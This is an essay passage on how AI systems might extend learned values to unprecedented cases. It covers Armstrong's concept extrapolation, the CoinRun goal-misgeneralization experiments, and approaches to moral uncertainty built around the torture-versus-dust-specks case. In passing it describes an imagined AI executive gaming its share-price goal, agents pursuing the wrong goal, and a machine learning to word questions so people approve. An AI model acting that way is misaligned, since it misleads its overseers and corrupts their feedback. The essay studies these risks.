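1. Notice that the concepts no longer apply clearly.
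2. Generate several extensions that all fit the old cases.
3. Choose among them.

An unprecedented case is easy to notice when it involves a number a million times larger than any in the training data, but harder to notice when it looks ordinary. Another reader warned Armstrong that no measure of uncertainty will catch every dangerous case in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree.

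Seeing new cases helps with the second step, even if nobody says how to judge them. Armstrong gives an example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast. Suppose a program learns to sort images that show either two handwritten zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could sort the images just as well by the upper left curve of one zero, or by hundreds of other details. If the program is then shown images with a zero above a one, those images are evidence that the top and bottom digits can vary separately, and that these are the features to distinguish.

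A machine can't observe 10^12 people with dust in their eyes as it can observe familiar cases. From a description alone, it could learn that more people are affected but not how to add up the harms. Infinitely many curves relating the number of people to the total harm would fit the familiar cases, so the machine's designers would have to decide which ones to consider.

The last step is sometimes trivial, as a car painted a new colour is still a car. Armstrong says that an old concept in physics usually has one clear successor, but temperature has at least two. One is the quantity that physicists now define using energy and entropy, and the other is the sensation of hot or cold. "Worse" seems similar, since it could mean more total harm or a graver harm to somebody. People can keep both concepts of temperature and use each where it suits them, but someone choosing between torture and specks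 needs a single verdict.

### An executive that makes teddy bears

Armstrong illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI chief executive. Its makers trained it to raise the share price, using examples of executives' decisions and the price changes that followed. He sets aside the obvious failure, in which the AI hacks the stock ticker. In his scenario, the AI has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as companions and personal assistants. It gives the prototypes to shareholders at their annual meeting.

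The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. But the AI had planned all of this, along with the benefits to the shareholders, who now own the only such teddies in existence. Owning them brings great prestige, and the teddies turn out to be supportive listeners that also make their owners more popular online.

Two concepts splinter in this story. Benefit to shareholders used to go with a high share price, but now the shares are worthless and their owners have something else they prize. Armstrong finds this unexpected but not morally puzzling, because you can try to work out what the teddies are worth to their owners and compare that with the lost money. Hardly anyone, though, has thought about whether it is acceptable to make the teddies at all, so people turn to comparisons with pets, servants, or other uses of human tissue. Armstrong himself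 felt that he needed to think more and to know whether the teddies could suffer, and that he might decide either way.

He concludes that our values rule out some answers here but don't settle on one, since a lot depends on how we hear about the case and which comparison we think of first. Hardly anyone would conclude, for example, that the AI should have hacked the stock ticker.

Armstrong designed the case to be ambiguous and invites readers to alter it until they hesitate, so their hesitation proves little. His distinction is still useful because our values may have the same kind of gap in the dust speck case. But learning whether the teddies feel pain might end our hesitation about them, whereas Yudkowsky's stipulations leave nothing to learn about the specks.

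### Tests in a video game

Researchers have studied a simple kind of splintering in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must dodge monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, programs learned to run to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the programs often missed it and still ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the result and reports that a program trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But this fix requires training examples that separate reaching the coin from reaching the end, and nobody can supply equally clear examples that separate rule A from rule B.

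In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to do without such examples. They first trained a standard program on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

Their own program also explored 50 of the new levels, without receiving any reward information. By comparing these levels with its training, it produced two candidate goals, one matching reaching the right-hand end and the other matching getting the coin. One version then pursued the average of the two. In another version, a person could look at a picture of success under each goal and choose the one with the coin, and the program trained further towards that goal.

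| Program | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program that only moves or jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard program | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Goal chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Judging by the crude program's score, the standard program probably got most of its coins only because they were in its path. Armstrong and his co-authors stress that their method uses no new information about rewards, which is true of the version that averages, but the best result also needed one answer from a person. Even with that answer, the program missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the paper doesn't separate mistakes about the goal from poor play. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, owns the algorithm, which makes the result harder for others to check.

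Aligned AI also published a test with photographs. In the training set, every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it, and all the other faces had the word "sad". A program had to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, using unlabelled photographs in which the two sometimes conflicted. The company reported that its method was right 92.5% of the time when a tenth of these unlabelled photographs were mismatched, while mostly random behaviour could score 75%.

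More recent studies have measured the problem but haven't tested this remedy. In the 2025 experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, language models mostly followed a user's preferred style instead of her moral value, but the researchers had told them to answer only "Option A" or "Option B". The experiment therefore can't show whether the models detected the ambiguity or would have asked about it if they could. The maze programs in Brown and Young's 2026 study also had no way to ask.

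In the interview, Armstrong says that theory can't establish whether values will extend safely, because there is no true essence of human value for a machine to find. He thinks researchers have to find out by experiment. In CoinRun, though, the experimenters could score a machine because they already knew that the coin was the right goal, whereas there is no agreed answer for 10^12 specks.

### Asking people

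The CoinRun result suggests asking a person whenever the candidates disagree. This works if she already has a view that the machine hasn't learned. But Armstrong thinks more feedback won't be enough if her preferences are underdefined.

If she has no settled view, the question helps to create one. A person might accept the teddies if they were first compared to pets, but not if they were first compared to slaves. The order of the arguments about the specks may matter in the same way, and so may the wording, as it did in the surveys. The machine would choose both, and if its training rewarded it for clear approval, it could learn to ask in whatever way produces a clear yes.

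Asking the person may also be difficult in practice. A program that sorts images can show someone two pictures, but one commenter on Armstrong's work pointed out that an advanced AI's concepts may be too abstract and complicated to display. You could instead give the AI the goal of finding out what the person would want, and let it work out how to ask. But how it asks would then depend on its goals, so the question would no longer be an independent check on them.

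Asking people the same question several times, in different words, would help show whether they have a settled view, but the machine still has to decide what to do if they don't.

### Acting only where the candidates agree

A more cautious machine could act only when the action is right under every candidate rule. Under both rule A and rule B, you should spare one person from torture when the alternative is fewer than a billion specks, so the machine could do that. For larger numbers the two rules give different answers, and the machine would not act.

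Two candidates leave the machine many actions to choose from, but a realistic list of candidates would be much longer. If 100 candidates each independently ruled out 5% of possible actions, only 0.95^100 of the actions, or about 0.6%, would remain. Real candidates would rule out many of the same actions, because they all fit the same familiar judgements, so the true share would be higher. But they would differ most on unprecedented actions, which are the ones the machine needs help with. Almost any policy that affects billions of people brings some of them a small harm or a small risk of a great one, and some candidate will rule out the policy for that reason.

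Removing the strangest candidate values would leave the machine freer to act. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that neither behaviour nor simplicity can identify them, so the designers would have to judge what people could plausibly value. If the specks will fall unless the machine acts, holding back is also a choice to let them fall.

### Idealised reflection

Perhaps a machine should do what people would want if they could reflect much better than they can now. Yudkowsky proposed a goal of this kind, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes his definition, which begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and adds the conditions that we were more like the people we wish we were and had grown up further together.

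Yudkowsky illustrated the appeal of a neutral procedure by imagining religious fundamentalists who are about to finish the first superintelligent AI. They consider how they would persuade an atheist in their position not to build his own preferences into it. Each side has a reason to accept a procedure that favours neither.

But people may still reach different conclusions after better reflection, and the same person may reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this by covering only wishes that converge, so it gives the machine nothing to act on when they don't.

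In an interview with AXRP, Armstrong lists several ways to extend values, two of which differ only in their order. A machine could start with people's particular judgements and then fit them to their views about what good values are like, or start with those general views and adjust the judgements. In the dust speck case, someone who starts with her horror at the torture may give up a step of the spectrum argument, while someone who starts with the principle that every person's discomfort counts equally may give up the horror. Both could be fully informed and consistent at the end. Armstrong says that nobody yet knows which methods on his list will work best, and that some may fail immediately.

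### Averaging over the candidates

If a machine can't choose between the rules, it could give each one a credence, meaning a probability that it is correct, and work out the expected harm. Suppose it gives rule A a credence of only 1% and rule B the other 99%. As before, a torture counts as 1, and 10^12 specks count as 1,000 under rule A and 0.01 under rule B. The expected harm of the specks is

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 10 + 0.0099, or about 10 tortures.

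The machine would therefore choose to have someone tortured to prevent the specks. It would choose even ten tortures, although it assigns a 99% probability to the specks being a hundredth as bad as one torture. Nearly all of the specks' expected harm comes from a rule to which it assigns a very low probability.

Lowering the credence in rule A stops helping once the number of specks is large enough. At 10^12 specks, rule A determines the choice if its credence is above about 0.1%. At 10^15, one in a million is enough, and at 3^^^3, one in a googolplex would be far more than enough. The machine ends up following whichever candidate rule produces the largest numbers, however implausible that rule is.

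Averaging did well in CoinRun because the two goals were compatible. A program can collect the coin and still head for the right-hand end, so it loses little by pursuing both. A machine must choose between the torture and the specks, so it can't satisfy both rules by doing a bit of each.

Some people will accept this result. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that a dam will burst and kill 1,000 people, it is reasonable to treat this as seriously as ten certain deaths. Dale and Saad (2024) note in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that many people consider it the default view that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way. On that view, Dagher, who thinks there is a probability of about 0.4 that harms simply add up, should choose the torture even though he believes that no number of specks can outweigh it.

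One difficulty with the comparison is that moral theories may not share a unit, while deaths are the same unit whether or not the dam bursts. Rules A and B do share a unit, because both count a torture as 1 and they nearly agree about a thousand specks. Voorhoeve's version of partial aggregation is harder to include in the average, because its totals depend on the alternatives and so don't measure how bad an outcome is. A designer would have to make up a scale for it.

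Dale and Saad also describe My Favourite Theory, the view that you should follow whichever theory you find most credible. Here that is rule B, so the machine spares the person. But it would do the same if its credence in rule A were 49%, however many tortures were at stake according to rule A.

### Moral parliaments and rescaled rules

A moral parliament is an imaginary assembly in which each rule has delegates in proportion to its credence. It is meant to give minority views some influence without letting them take over. Rule A, with a credence of 1%, gets one of 100 seats, and its delegate can't gain votes by claiming that the stakes are enormous. The other 99 delegates vote to spare the person.

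But an assembly that ignores claims about enormous stakes will sometimes ignore stakes that matter. Suppose rule A has 49 seats and rule B has 51, and the machine can prevent either 10^12 specks or an injury that counts as 0.011 of a torture. Under rule B, the injury is worse than the specks by only 0.001 of a torture. Under rule A, the specks are about 90,000 times as bad as the injury. A simple majority vote still prevents the injury, because rule B has more seats.

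Letting the delegates bargain would help, because Rule B's delegates could give way here, where they have little to lose, in return for support on something they care about more. The outcome would then depend on which issues come up together and which kinds of deal the designers allow. With enough issues to trade, even a small group of delegates might get its way on the specks. The judgements people supplied don't show which bargaining rules are right.

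Rescaling instead limits the problem by putting every rule's scores in the same range. For instance, a machine could divide each rule's scores by the greatest harm that rule assigns to any option. For one torture against 10^12 specks, rule A's scores become 0.001 for the torture and 1 for the specks, while rule B's stay at 1 and 0.01. With a credence of 1% in rule A, the specks now have an expected score of about 0.02 and the torture about 0.99, so the machine chooses the specks.

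One cost is again that the size of the stakes hardly matters, since 10^12 specks and 3^^^3 specks both get a score of 1 under rule A. Another is that the decision can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the credence in rule A is 60%, and compare the expected scores with and without a third option, in which 10^15 people get a speck:

| Option | Expected score with two options | Expected score with three options |
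|---|---|---|
| One torture | 0.401 | 0.400 |
| 10^12 specks | 0.604 | 0.005 |
| 10^15 specks | not available | 0.604 |

With two options, the machine chooses the torture because it has the lower score. Under rule A, adding the third option, 10^15 specks, makes 10^12 specks look tiny by comparison, so the machine chooses the 10^12 specks instead. Everyone agrees that 10^15 specks are worse than 10^12, so it is hard to see why adding that option should decide whether someone is tortured.

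You could avoid this by using one fixed scale for every choice. But rule A has no greatest possible harm, so the designers would have to pick a largest number of people. If they picked 3^^^3, ordinary harms would shrink to practically nothing under rule A, and the rule would have no influence on ordinary decisions.

Averaging the logarithms of the harms reduces the problem at 10^12 specks, where rule A would then need a credence of more than 40% to prevail. But taking the logarithm removes only one layer from the tower of exponents for 3^^^3, so with that many specks rule A would prevail even at a credence of one in a trillion.

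### Whether people extend their own values safely

Armstrong wants machines to extend values about as well as people do, which he thinks is tolerably well. His favourite example is the statement in the American Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal. Its authors didn't intend women to vote, but he sees the suffragettes' cause as a fairly direct extension of their words. He thinks the way people extend values depends on accidents but rarely leads to disaster, at least when they have to carry out their plans. When people do go badly wrong, he expects them to do something actively evil, whereas a machine is more likely to be lethally indifferent.

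The example offers only limited reassurance, because the people who judge the extension a success have inherited it. If the idea of equality had developed in another direction, people might now be just as satisfied with the result.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, worries that human values may fail outside familiar conditions. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can be badly wrong about slightly altered ones, and he suspects that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments can mislead people in a similar way. He thinks careful reasoning might eventually lead people to the right judgements if they have enough time and friendly company, but that it will often be wrong before then, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever get there.

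Dai grants that feeling and reasoning can check each other, because people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, or people can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Even when this safeguard works, it isn't clear what a confused person can safely do. Dai thinks it often protects people from being manipulated by each other, though he suggests that it failed in the cases of Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults. He doubts that it would hold against something much better than people at finding its weaknesses.

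Another researcher replied that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved, though quick judgements probably wouldn't work well there. That is true, but many of the clearest successes are in science and engineering, where results often reveal mistakes. Armstrong's condition that people have to carry out their plans probably matters for the same reason. People who put a moral idea into practice can see whom it hurts, and the victims can object. American women won a constitutional guarantee of the vote 144 years after the Declaration, and people argued throughout that time. Armstrong's example is therefore better evidence for extending values slowly, through changes people can reverse, than for having a machine extend them on its own and act at once.

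Many people feel torn about the dust speck case, so the safeguard Dai describes seems to be working. Feeling torn gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show which of their reactions is mistaken.

### Debunking arguments and the values an AI should have

A machine might also change its values because of an argument about where they came from. Dale and Saad ask you to imagine learning that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. Similarly, according to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our values without tracking what is really right, so we are not justified in holding them.

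Some of these arguments, if sound, would undermine every moral belief, while others would undermine only particular ones. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Someone could extend this to the specks by arguing that our ancestors lived in small groups and gained nothing from caring about billions of strangers. But natural selection presumably also shaped the belief that pain is bad, and the case for adding up specks relies on that belief. A debunker has to explain why the argument undermines the refusal to add up pains but not the belief that pain is bad.

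Dale and Saad don't take a side on whether such arguments succeed, but they argue that designers have to deal with them either way. If a sweeping version is right, nobody knows which values to give an AI. If a narrower version is right, designers may have to drop some values, give others more weight, or take seriously a view they had dismissed. Even if no version is right, a capable AI may come across one after its release and change its values in response.

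They doubt that designers could prevent this by hiding the arguments, since an AI with internet access would probably find them. Training an AI to respond to good debunking arguments is risky too. It might learn to give up prejudice against other species on the grounds that it grew out of tribal loyalty, and then, on the same grounds, stop valuing friends and family.

Dale and Saad doubt that designers should simply give an AI people's present preferences, because some people are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor. But they also don't want an AI to revise its values whenever it meets a clever argument. They recommend that it err towards changing too little, and that people be able to correct it later. They argue that a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, and that even a good response wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe.

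Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common sense. The copies read made-up evidence of a suspect evolutionary origin for the belief that early death is bad. They then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. If the vote has to be unanimous, a single vote against blocks the killing. Dale and Saad propose this test but don't report running it.

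They accept that such a parliament would often fail to act, and that this would be a serious drawback in combat or when driving on a motorway. The parliament would also use more computing power than a single AI, though they don't think this matters much.

Their advice to change too little assumes that an AI's starting values are reasonably safe. That assumption is in doubt in the specks case, because a machine that had learned rule A would choose the torture without any new argument, and protecting its values from change would protect that choice too. The requirement that people can correct the machine is more useful here, provided they find out what it plans to do before it acts.

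A parliament that included both rules would deadlock, so whatever was already happening would continue. If the specks were about to fall and only torturing someone would stop them, nobody would be tortured. If someone was already being tortured and only the specks would end it, the torture would continue.
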